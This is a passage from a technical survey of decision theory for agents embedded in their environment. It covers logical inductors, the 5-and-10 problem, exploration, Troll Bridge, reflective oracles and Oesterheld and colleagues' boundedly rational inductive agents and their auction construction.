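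AIXI doesn't need the denominator, because it treats its own actions as inputs it can set freely. An agent that is part of its environment is a program running there, and its action is the program's output. Garrabrant points out in *What Would I Do?* that the output of a deterministic program is a logical fact. A logical inductor therefore assigns a probability to "$A = 10$" as it would to any other sentence, so the agent has beliefs about what it will do before it has decided. If it is almost sure that it won't take some action, the denominator is close to zero, and the ratio may rest on very little evidence.

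### The 5-and-10 problem

Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows the rule failing on a trivial decision. On day $n$ the agent outputs $A_n$, which is either 5 or 10, and its utility is $U_n = A_n/10$, so the right output is always 10. Using expectations from a logical inductor, the agent outputs 5 if $\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10)$, and 10 otherwise. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that makes the agent settle on 5.

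The construction relies on conditional bets, which a trader can build from ordinary shares. To bet that utility will be low if the agent takes 10, the trader sells one share of "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n = 1$" and buys a fraction of a share of "$A_n = 10$". Suppose the prices are 0.0002 and 0.02, so that the market's expected utility given 10 is about 0.01. The trader sells the first share for 0.0002 and spends that on 0.01 of a share of "$A_n = 10$". If the agent then takes 5, both sentences are false, so the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes 10, the trader owes a dollar and collects one cent.

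Now let one trader start with most of the money in the market. Each day it bets enough to hold the expected utility of 5 at about 0.5 and that of 10 at about 0, and nobody else can afford to move these figures much. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and outputs 5. Its utility is 0.5, so the trader breaks even on its bets about 5, and its bets about 10 are void. It starts the next day with as much money as before and does the same again. (This assumes that the market learns each day's action and utility before the next day's trading. If the news takes longer, the trader can use the trick on days that are further apart.)

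The logical induction criterion doesn't rule this out. A rival trader can bet at excellent odds that 10 pays more, but its bets are void too because the agent avoids 10, so it never makes any money. The market therefore keeps valuing 10 at nothing, which is why the agent keeps avoiding it.

This is a worst-case result, since it shows only that some logical inductors fail. In the comments, a reader asked whether the rich trader was representative of the difficulty. The reply was that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to reason about worst cases, and that problems found this way probably correspond to real ones. The reader had also suggested adding traders that bet on every action having at least a small probability. That doesn't help, because a conditional bet is void whenever the agent doesn't take the action, however likely the action seemed beforehand, so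 the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes 10.

### Exploration

The usual way to make this happen is exploration, which means taking an action that does not look best in order to learn what it leads to. Garrabrant's exploring agent first compares the probability it assigns to each of its own outputs with a small threshold $\varepsilon$. If the probability of 5 is below $\varepsilon$, it outputs 5. Otherwise, if the probability of 10 is below $\varepsilon$, it outputs 10. If neither is below $\varepsilon$, it compares the two conditional expectations as before.

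An agent that took 5 every day would learn to expect 5. Its probability of taking 10 would fall below $\varepsilon$, and the rule would then make it take 10. So the agent takes 10 on roughly a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days, and no efficient trader can pick out those days in advance. The self-referential sentences in the previous section are unpredictable in the same way.

The rich trader's bets about 10 now sometimes count. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the trader has to sell five shares a day to keep the price down. The agent takes 10 about once in a hundred days, and the trader loses nearly \$5 each time, so a fortune of \$1,000 lasts about 20,000 days. Once the money is gone, the expected utility of 10 can rise to its true value, and the agent takes 10 on all but about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days.

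Forced exploration also makes the agent try actions it has every reason to avoid. If every decision includes an option that would destroy the agent, and the agent explores that option 1% of the time, its chance of surviving 500 decisions is $0.99^{500}$, which is less than 1%. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) predicts that an agent would remove forced exploration from its own code as it became more capable. A better reason to explore, according to the post, is the belief that an action isn't an irreversible trap and will teach the agent enough to outweigh the short-term loss. The agents discussed here can't reason this way because they score each day's utility separately, with no total in which better decisions later could make up for a loss today.

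Exploration also means the agent can take the same action for two different reasons. It can choose 10 because 10 looks best, or because the exploration rule forces it to. A deliberate choice and a forced one can take different amounts of computing time, and other agents may be able to predict one but not the other. If the environment responds to predictions, what the agent learns from exploring may not hold for its deliberate choices.

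### A predictor with the agent's own beliefs

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a small sum that is there for certain. Garrabrant's version uses the agent's own probabilities as the prediction:

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100\,\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 5)}{1000}$$

The agent gets a little more utility for taking 10, but much more for having been expected to take 5. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that takes 5 except when exploring gets a utility of $(5 + 99)/1000 = 0.104$ on a typical day, while one that takes 10 except when exploring gets $(10+1)/1000 = 0.011$.

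The agent ends up with a utility of 0.011. On any given day, the agent can look up $\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 5)$, and its value is the same whichever action the agent then takes. Utility is therefore $5/1000$ higher conditional on taking 10 than conditional on taking 5, whatever the prediction. Exploration confirms this, because the prediction doesn't depend on whether the agent explores that day. The agent learns to take 10, its probability for 5 falls to $\varepsilon$, and it loses the large reward.

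Some decision theorists would say that the agent is choosing correctly. According to causal decision theory, an agent should compare what its actions bring about, and today's action can't change a prediction the market has already made. But the prediction is low because the agent reliably takes 10, and an agent that could fix its policy in advance would fix it at 5. (The section on keeping to a plan takes up choices made in advance.)

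The same agent chooses correctly with a better predictor. If the prediction always matches the action, utility is 0.105 for taking 5 and 0.010 for taking 10. The agent sees this difference when it explores, and learns to take 5. So the rule's success depends on whether the predictor has more information about the agent's action than the agent does.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. When the agent defects while exploring, the opponent hasn't foreseen it and still cooperates, so defecting looks better than cooperating. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects as well.

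An agent could instead judge each action only by what happened when it took that action while exploring. This is meant to imitate a randomised trial, but it can fail against a strong predictor. Suppose a disaster that causes a loss of 2 happens with probability 0.01. A blackmailer who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter demanding 1 if the disaster is coming or the agent would pay, but not if both are true. When the agent gets a letter and explores by paying, the disaster never happens, so it loses 1. When it explores by refusing, the disaster always happens, so it loses 2. The agent therefore learns to pay, although paying has no effect on the disaster. An agent that always pays loses $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2 = 1.01$ a round on average, while one that never pays loses 0.02.

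Exploring by contradicting one's own predictions can fail even more completely. Suppose the box is transparent, and a perfect predictor fills it only if the agent would respond to a full box by taking it alone. If the agent kept seeing full boxes, it would learn that it always takes only the full box, and its probability for doing so would approach 1. But once that probability exceeded $1 - \varepsilon$, the exploration rule would make the agent take both boxes if it saw a full one, so the predictor would leave the box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only finitely many times, and after that the box is always empty.

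*Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers letting other players foresee when the agent will explore. This helps in problems like Newcomb's, because the agent can learn that predictably taking a certain action brings a reward. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the other player can exploit an agent that predictably cooperates, so the agent probably learns to defect. The post proposes exploring over policies instead of single actions. In a game with simultaneous moves, for example, a policy could map the agent's prediction of the other player to a move.

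### Exploring less and less

With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the agent never stops making deliberate mistakes. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits its idea to Garrabrant, looks for a way to explore at a rate that falls to zero while still bankrupting every trader that keeps the agent away from a good action.

Exploring with probability $2^{-n}$ on day $n$ is too little. The expected number of explorations over all time is $\sum_n 2^{-n} = 1$, so a rich trader can survive them. A rate of $1/n$ can also be too little, even though $\sum_n 1/n$ is infinite, because the trader can bet only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores with probability $2^{-k}$ on the $k$-th of these days, so the expected number of explorations on them is again finite. If those are the important days, the agent can choose wrongly on every one of them.

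When exploration depends on the agent's own predictions, the trader may lose nothing on such days. A second trader can hold the price of the neglected action just above $1/n$, so that the exploration rule never triggers. The second trader loses about $1/n$ a share each time, and if the days are sparse enough, its total loss is finite.

The solution is to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a trader could pick out. Give each efficiently computable set $X$ of days a positive weight $p(X)$, with the weights adding up to 1. On day $n$, explore with probability

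$$\varepsilon_n = \sum_X p(X)\,X_n, \qquad X_n = \begin{cases} 1/k & \text{if } n \text{ is the } k\text{-th day in } X \\ 0 & \text{if } n \text{ is not in } X \end{cases}$$

Each $X_n$ and the weighted sum go to zero as $n$ grows. But over any infinite set $X$ of days, the expected number of explorations is at least $p(X)(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \ldots)$, which is infinite. A trader that opposes a good action on every day in $X$ eventually runs out of money.

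It may take a very long time. If $p(X)$ is 0.001, the expected number of explorations from the set's own term in the formula reaches one only after about $e^{1000}$ days in $X$, or roughly $10^{434}$. This guarantee, like the theorems about logical induction, is about the limit.

Slow feedback complicates the proof that exploration happens infinitely often. The natural argument is that if exploration stopped, a trader could profit by selling overpriced shares in "the agent explores today". But if feedback on whether the agent explored arrives only much later, the trader's open bets accumulate and its possible losses have no limit. If it bets less often to avoid this, it may trade only on a sparse set of days, on which the prices it can collect add up to a finite sum. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) raised this objection. Its author later added that the delay isn't really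 an issue if it has a bound that is easy enough to compute, because some subsequence of days then has good enough feedback for the argument to work.

No schedule solves the problem of irreversible actions. If one action would destroy all future value, the agent must never take it, but every schedule that meets the requirement above makes the agent try it infinitely often. *Density Zero Exploration* therefore claims optimal behaviour in the limit only when the effects of actions are short-term.

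### Proofs in place of trials

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent doesn't need to try 10, because it can prove what would happen. A comment on *Two Major Obstacles* suggests requiring the market's prices to be consistent with the logical rules for "and", "or" and "not", and giving probability 1 to every sentence that already has a proof. Since $U_n$ is $A_n/10$ by definition, "if $A_n = 10$ then $U_n = 1$" has a short proof. The sentences "$A_n = 10$" and "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n = 1$" must then have the same price. If that price is above zero, their ratio is 1, and the agent takes 10.

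The commenter accepts that this settles only the simple example, which Garrabrant meant as an illustration. Decisions are harder when the agent can't prove what an action leads to with the computing power it has and must generalise from experience, like the pump operator in the opening section, who has no proof that the pump will run.

Proofs may also disrupt the original construction by Garrabrant and colleagues. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) points to a loophole in how their algorithm limits traders' budgets. The algorithm scales down an order only if the order could lose too much in some plausible world. In the earlier example, "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n = 1$" costs 0.0002 and "$A_n = 10$" costs 0.02. Once the proof linking them has arrived, the two are worth the same in every plausible world, so a trader can buy the cheap one and sell the expensive one without risk. The trader's budget therefore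 doesn't limit the order, and even a poor trader can place one too large for the rich trader to counter.

The post concludes that the argument that an agent gets stuck at 5 is invalid for the standard algorithm. Its author strongly suspects that the order in which the theorem prover supplies proofs can make any given logical inductor settle on either action. If so, the agent's choice would depend on that order, which has no bearing on which action is better.

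### Troll Bridge

Relying on proofs brings its own problems because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, whenever arithmetic proves "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true" for a sentence $S$, it also proves $S$.

Suppose an agent searches for proofs about what its actions yield, and let $S$ be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The agent takes 5 if it finds a proof of $S$. If $S$ has a proof, then the agent takes 5 and gets 5. The claim about 10 is also true, because the agent doesn't take 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. So arithmetic proves that if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves $S$ itself, and an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes 5.

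The standard defence is the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. An agent whose logic is consistent can never find such a proof, so it never has to act on the rule. Exploration serves the same purpose for agents that use probabilities, by stopping them from becoming too sure of what they will do.

*Troll Bridge* presents a decision problem, based mainly on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule leads to another bad argument. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, crossing when the bridge blows up is worth $-10$, and staying put is worth 0.

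The most troubling version uses probabilities. The agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes and probability 1 to anything it proves. If it gives probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, which is the chicken rule. If it gives probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

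Let $C$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is $-10$". Suppose $C$ has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses. Since the agent believes what it can prove, it expects $-10$ from crossing and 0 from staying, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule and not to maximize expected utility. The bridge therefore blows up, and the agent's utility is $-10$. This argument can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that if $C$ has a proof, $C$ is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves $C$, and the agent doesn't cross.

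The agent refuses to cross because it is certain of an explosion if it does. If it gave an explosion a probability of 1 in 1,000, crossing would have an expected utility of $0.999 \times 10 - 0.001 \times 10 = 9.98$. Because it is certain, it would refuse even if an explosion had a utility of only $-0.000001$. The argument was stated for a logically omniscient agent, but *Troll Bridge* maintains that it works for any agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

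In the comments, one reader defended the agent by arguing that staying put seems sensible if crossing would mean its reasoning had gone wrong, since the troll punishes faulty reasoning. The reply compared crossing the bridge to making a chess move. A player working out what a move leads to shouldn't start by assuming that only a mad player would make it, because whether the move is mad depends on what it leads to. The two sides disagree about whether a hypothetical action should count as evidence about the reasoning that produced it, as it always does under conditioning.

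Troll Bridge also has a version for agents that explore, in which the troll blows up the bridge on exploration days. *Musings on Exploration* considers this a weak objection to conditioning, because a troll could punish almost any agent for exploring. *Troll Bridge* accepts that an agent that learns only by trial and error may never learn to cross, but notes that it will cross if it starts out optimistic enough. No starting belief about the bridge helps an agent that reasons logically. *Troll Bridge* also claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, earning a reward of 10 each time, and then discover the argument against crossing and stop.

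*Passing Troll Bridge* gives a partial solution. It changes the budget rule so that each trader can move only a limited number of shares at a time, so a small trader can no longer use a proof that crossing is bad to place an unlimited bet and overrule the rest of the market. In this version crossing safely is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0, and one rich trader keeps the expected utility of crossing above 0.505. The agent crosses, the bridge holds except on exploration days, and the rich trader makes money on average. The proof of this result assumes that news about crossings arrives in an order that doesn't favour explosions. It also relies on a result about gamblers with unequal fortunes that the author considers very likely but didn't prove.

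The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, since some efficient traders can exploit it, although the author says every theorem in the original paper still holds. The market's success also depends on which traders start with the most money. The rich trader that gets this agent across the bridge acts much like the one that kept the earlier agent at 5, except that its beliefs happen to be right.

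In updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned some fact. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) tries to adapt this theory to agents with limited computing power. One post in the series, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, separates an action's effects on the future from its effects on the past and on other possible courses of events. It also adds a correction for cases where the agent's past self expected its later self to choose badly, and limits how much everything except the effects on the future can influence the choice.

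Relying on a logical inductor to estimate this influence is risky, for much the same reason as in the 5-and-10 problem. A trader can push a price to an extreme by spending a fraction of a cent, so it can exaggerate an action's effect at almost no risk. An auction would make such claims expensive, because a trader would have to pay as soon as it called an action valuable and would get any refund only the next day. No one has yet worked out how to build such an auction into the design. The next section explains how Oesterheld and colleagues avoid assigning rewards to untaken actions at all.

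### Universal agents that predict themselves

The same difficulty appears without a market if an agent uses Bayes' rule to predict both its own actions and its observations. Suppose each hypothesis $\nu$ assigns probabilities to whole histories, including actions, and the agent's beliefs are the mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu$, where $w_\nu$ is the starting weight of $\nu$. The agent can condition $\xi$ on each possible action and compare the results.

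For this to work well, one of the hypotheses should correctly describe the world, including the agent. This is hard to arrange because an agent that uses all the hypotheses is usually more complex than any of them, as AIXI is.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, get around this. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $M$ may itself call the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong, but if the oracle answers at random with equal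 chances, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so random answers are allowed. A fixed-point theorem shows that a single oracle can handle all such programs. Agents that use it can be among the things they have hypotheses about.

Even then, the agent learns reliably only about actions it takes. Let $\mu$ be the true hypothesis, with starting weight $w$. The mixture gives every history at least $w$ times its true probability, so the expected value of $\ln(\mu/\xi)$ is never more than $\ln(1/w)$, however long the history. This logarithm is a sum of terms for the actions and terms for the observations that follow them. Keeping only the terms for observations gives

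$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_a \mu(a \mid h_{t-1})\, D_t(a)\Big] \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $D_t(a)$ is the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities of what follows action $a$, a measure of error that is zero if the prediction is exact. Each error counts in proportion to the probability of the action. If $w = 2^{-100}$ and the agent takes an action 1% of the time, its total expected error about that action is at most about 6,900 over all time, so the error must shrink. If the agent never takes the action, the inequality places no limit on the error.

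The 5-and-10 problem shows what this permits. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses that assign the same small positive probability to taking 10 each day and the same utility, 0.5, to taking 5. Taking 10 has utility 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. If the pessimistic hypothesis starts with nine times the weight of the other, the expected utility of taking 10 is 0.1, so the agent takes 5. Both hypotheses predicted this equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at nine to one forever. Starting weight has the same effect here as the rich trader's money.

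In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, Cole Wyeth and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of Bayesian agents that reason about the class. When the agents know the rules of a repeated game, each learns to predict how the others actually play, but may not learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes. When they don't know the rules, the convergence result is for agents that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, so it tries actions that it would reject if it averaged over all its hypotheses. This exploration can lead an agent into an irreversible mistake.

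*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that start from a Solomonoff-style joint prior over their own actions and observations. Such an agent is uncertain about itself, so its own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. This allows forms of cooperation that agents can't reach if they treat their actions as free inputs. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, for example, the agent may expect that if it defects, its copy will too, and therefore cooperate. If it always cooperates, it never tests that expectation. The earlier agent lost half its utility because of this kind of untested belief, but here such a belief can keep both players cooperating.

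## Learning to choose by testing hypotheses that promise rewards

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent never discovered that its low estimate for 10 was wrong, because bets about an action it didn't take were void. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid such bets by giving untaken options no reward. Their agent compares rules for choosing, called hypotheses, by the reward it received when it followed them.

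The agent faces a series of decision problems. In round $t$ it sees a finite list of options, chooses an option $c_t$ and estimates the reward as $e_t$, then receives the actual reward $r_t$, which is between 0 and 1. The list can change from round to round, and the reward can depend on anything, including the agent's own program. A hypothesis $h$ has the same form as the agent. In each round it recommends an option $h^c_t$ and promises a reward $h^e_t$.

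### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

The theory has to handle problems such as the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which the agent chooses between a sure option and a contrary option. The sure option pays 1/2. The contrary option pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent always takes the option that has the higher reward, and is deterministic and logically omniscient, so it knows which option it will take. If it will take the sure option, the contrary option is worth 1, so it takes that instead. If it will take the contrary option, that option is worth 0, so it takes the sure one. In both cases the agent does the opposite of what it knows it will do, so no such agent can exist.

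Oesterheld and colleagues admit that the offer is extreme and unrealistic, but games between rational players have the same features. Each player reasons about what the other will do, and may gain by proving the other's prediction wrong.

The problem is much simpler if we consider only the rewards the agent receives. When the agent takes the sure option, it always gives a reward of 1/2, and when the agent takes the contrary option, it always gives 0. So an agent that learns only from rewards it has received never sees the contrary option give 1.

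### The criterion

The first requirement is that the agent does not overestimate its rewards in the long run. For every margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there must be a round after which

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le \varepsilon$$

By itself this asks very little. An agent that always estimates 0 satisfies it whatever it chooses.

The other requirement, coverage, stops the agent from keeping its estimates low without a reason. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round $t$ if $h^e_t > e_t$, and the agent is then said to reject it. To justify rejecting a hypothesis, the agent needs a test set $M$, which is a set of rounds in which it took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's empirical record on those rounds is

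$$\ell_T(h, M) = \sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h^e_t)$$

If a hypothesis promises 0.9 and yields 0.5, its record falls by 0.4 with every test. The agent covers $h$ if it rejects $h$ only finitely often, or if the record goes to $-\infty$ along the rounds in which the agent rejects $h$. So to cover a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent does, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards must keep falling short of what it promised.

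A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for a class of hypotheses is an agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the class. Coverage raises its estimates to what a reliable hypothesis promises, and because it does not overestimate, its rewards must keep up with those estimates. In the 5-and-10 problem, if a hypothesis recommends 10 and promises a reward of 1, the agent gets that reward in every test, so a BRIA that covers the hypothesis can't keep choosing 5.

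Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent that does without promises and follows whichever rule has earned the most on average can end up preferring a worse rule. Suppose the agent picks a number each day and receives that number as its reward. On odd days it can choose 0.2 or 0.4, and on even days 0.6 or 0.9. One rule always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and the largest number otherwise. If the agent tests the first rule only on odd days and the second only on even days, the first earns 0.4 a day and the second 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. A BRIA instead lets the first rule promise 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days. The rule keeps both promises exactly, so the BRIA can reject it only finitely often, whichever days it uses for testing.

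Choosing the test days at random, as in a randomised trial, would also remove this bias, but only if the randomness is independent of the decision problems. Any deterministic schedule of tests is biased on some series of problems.

### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero, and bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis, winner or not, also gets an allowance, for example

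$$A(n, i) = \frac{1}{n\, i^2}$$

for hypothesis number $i$ in round $n$.

An agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer in every round. Hypothesis 1 on its list recommends the contrary option and promises a reward of 1. Hypothesis 2 recommends the sure option and promises 0.5. Their allowances in the first round are 1 and 0.25.

| Round | Bold: wealth | Bold: bid | Cautious: wealth | Cautious: bid | Winner | Reward |
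|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | bold (tie) | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | bold | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | bold | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 | cautious | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | bold | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.50 | cautious | 0.5 |

In round 2 the bold hypothesis bids everything it has, wins, and gets nothing back, so it has only its allowance of 0.50 for round 3. By round 4 it can't match the bid of the cautious hypothesis, which pays 0.46 and receives 0.5. The bold hypothesis wins again each time it has saved slightly more than 0.5, as it does in rounds 5, 8 and 13. After that, each wait is about 1.65 times as long as the one before because the allowance shrinks, and the bold hypothesis wins only about 28 of the first million rounds. In nearly all the others, the agent takes the sure option and correctly estimates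 0.5.

The agent can't overestimate for long, because no hypothesis can bid more than its wealth. Wealth is therefore never negative, and all of it comes from allowances and rewards, so the agent's total overestimation is at most the total allowance paid so far. With the formula above, this limit is about 24 after a million rounds, or an average of 0.00002 a round.

Coverage holds because each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid but loses the auction, its wealth must be less than its promise, and so less than 1. It must therefore have lost almost all of its allowance on rounds it won, when the rewards fell short of its bids. Its promises were at least as high as those bids, so its record is below 1 minus its total allowance, and this bound goes to $-\infty$ as the allowance grows.

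### The cost in computing time

The auction is computable if a program can list the hypotheses, and it takes only slightly longer than running them (Theorem 1). If each hypothesis takes at most some constant times $g(t)$ steps in round $t$, a BRIA can run in time proportional to $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ can grow arbitrarily slowly as long as it is quickly computable. For hypotheses that take about $t^2$ steps, $t^2 \log t$ is enough. The auction starts with a few hypotheses and admits more over time, giving no allowance to those still waiting, so it handles only finitely many at once. It only has to run the active hypotheses and find the highest bid, whereas the logical induction algorithm has to search for prices that balance every trader's orders.

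The extra factor is unavoidable. By Theorem 2, a BRIA that covers every hypothesis running in time proportional to $g(t)$ can't run within that limit, provided it infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1. If it could, a hypothesis within the limit could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. This hypothesis would outpromise the agent infinitely often, but the agent would never test it, because the agent never takes the option it recommends.

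### Guaranteed and pseudorandom payoffs

Suppose that in each round a quick calculation can find an option $a_t$ and a number $L_t$ such that taking $a_t$ earns the agent at least $L_t$. By Theorem 3, the long-run average reward of a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses is then at least the average of the $L_t$. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends $a_t$ and promises $L_t$. Its record can never be negative, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least $L_t$, and its average reward can't stay below its average estimate.

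In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the sure option guarantees 1/2, so every such BRIA earns at least 1/2 per round on average. The contrary option pays nothing when taken, so the fraction of rounds in which the agent takes it must go to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues also read Theorem 3 as protection against schemes that extract money from the agent, including Dutch books, though only in the limit. If the agent can always choose a guaranteed payoff, it averages at least that much over many rounds.

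Bets on the digits of $\pi$ need a further result, because no single bet guarantees anything above 0. Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can take either the value of the $2^t$-th binary digit or a sure payment $x_t$. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises $x_t$, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises $1/2 - \varepsilon$. If the agent can't predict the digits, it can't pick test rounds in which the digit is usually 0. Rewards on the tests then average 1/2, and this hypothesis's record rises by about $\varepsilon$ per test. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often too, however small $\varepsilon > 0$ is.

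Its average reward must therefore be at least the average of the larger of $x_t$ and 1/2. If the sure payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, this average is 0.55 a round. Always taking the digit or always taking the payment earns an average of 0.5. Without predicting digits, the agent can reach 0.55 only by taking the payment when it is 0.6 and the digit when the payment is 0.4, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

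Theorem 4 generalises this to any option whose payoffs are pseudorandom with means $\mu_t$, in much the same sense as for logical inductors. A BRIA then earns at least the average of the $\mu_t$ in the long run. The payoffs must look random to the BRIA itself, which has slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If it could predict the payoffs, it might test a good hypothesis only in rounds where the payoff would be low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for truly random payoffs and another standard definition of pseudorandomness.

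### Games between BRIAs

When two BRIAs play each other, each one's reward depends on what the other does. Theorem 5 describes which patterns of joint play can result in the long run. A player's maximin value is the most it can guarantee with a single fixed action, whatever the other player does. By Theorem 3, each BRIA earns at least this much on average, provided its class includes the simplest hypotheses. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than its maximin value, there is a pair of BRIAs whose long-run play comes as close to that pattern as one likes.

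In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player can guarantee the maximin value of 0.2 by defecting. To get cooperation, the proof has both agents cooperate in, say, 95% of rounds, always with an estimated reward of 0.5. They use the remaining rounds to test hypotheses, and whenever one agent is testing, the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 then receives 0.2, so its record falls by 0.7 per test. Both agents get at least $0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.57$ a round on average, which is more than they estimate.

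BRIAs can cooperate even though they consider only the current round. In the folk theorems for repeated games, by contrast, players cooperate because defecting now would reduce their later rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues see BRIAs' ability to cooperate as an advantage of the theory, since regret-minimizing learners, for example, always end up defecting.

But the agents in the proof cooperate because they coordinate their tests, and they can ignore favourable evidence. Suppose a hypothesis recommends cooperating and promises 0.55. Its promise holds in the 95% of rounds when both players cooperate, but the agents never count those rounds as tests. They test the hypothesis only when the other player defects, so each test yields 0 and they can reject the hypothesis forever. The criterion permits this because a test set need not include every round in which the agent happened to follow the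 recommendation.

The theorem also permits much worse outcomes. If both players defect in 99% of rounds and both cooperate in the rest, each averages 0.204, which is above 0.2, so some pair of BRIAs plays very nearly like that. The proof doesn't use the auction, so it doesn't show what two auction-based agents would do.

### Comparison with regret minimization

In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner chooses repeatedly and sees only the reward of the option it chose. In the adversarial version, the rewards need not follow any fixed probabilities. Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more reward it would have received by following the best of a given set of rules. A common standard is that the average regret per round goes to zero. Regret depends on the rewards that untaken options would have given, so it is undefined in the BRIA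 setting unless the problem specifies those rewards.

The Simplified Adversarial Offer does supply them, and a deterministic agent can't meet the standard there. Suppose the agent takes the sure option in a fraction $q$ of rounds, earning $q/2$ on average. Always taking the sure option would have earned 1/2. Always taking the contrary option would have earned $q$, because it would have paid 1 in exactly the rounds when the agent declined it. The agent's regret is the larger of $(1-q)/2$ and $q/2$, which is at least 1/4.

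Independent randomness solves this. Suppose the environment sets the payoffs without seeing the agent's coin flips, for example by running a separate copy of the agent with its own flips. If the agent takes each option with probability 1/2, both are worth 1/2 on average, so it has nothing to regret. Algorithms such as Exp4, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, can drive average regret to zero under this condition. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomize this way in practice, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on it.

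Their stronger objection is that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. They use a version of Newcomb's problem in which $p$ is the agent's probability of taking option $a_1$. That option pays $1/4 + p/2$, and option $a_2$ always pays $p/4$ more. The agent's expected reward and regret are

$$\frac14 + \frac p2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{4} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Reward and regret both increase with $p$. An agent that always takes $a_1$ gets a reward of 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes $a_2$ gets a reward of 1/4 and has no regret. A causal decision theorist might still defend $a_2$, since it gives at least as much reward as $a_1$ whatever $p$ is.

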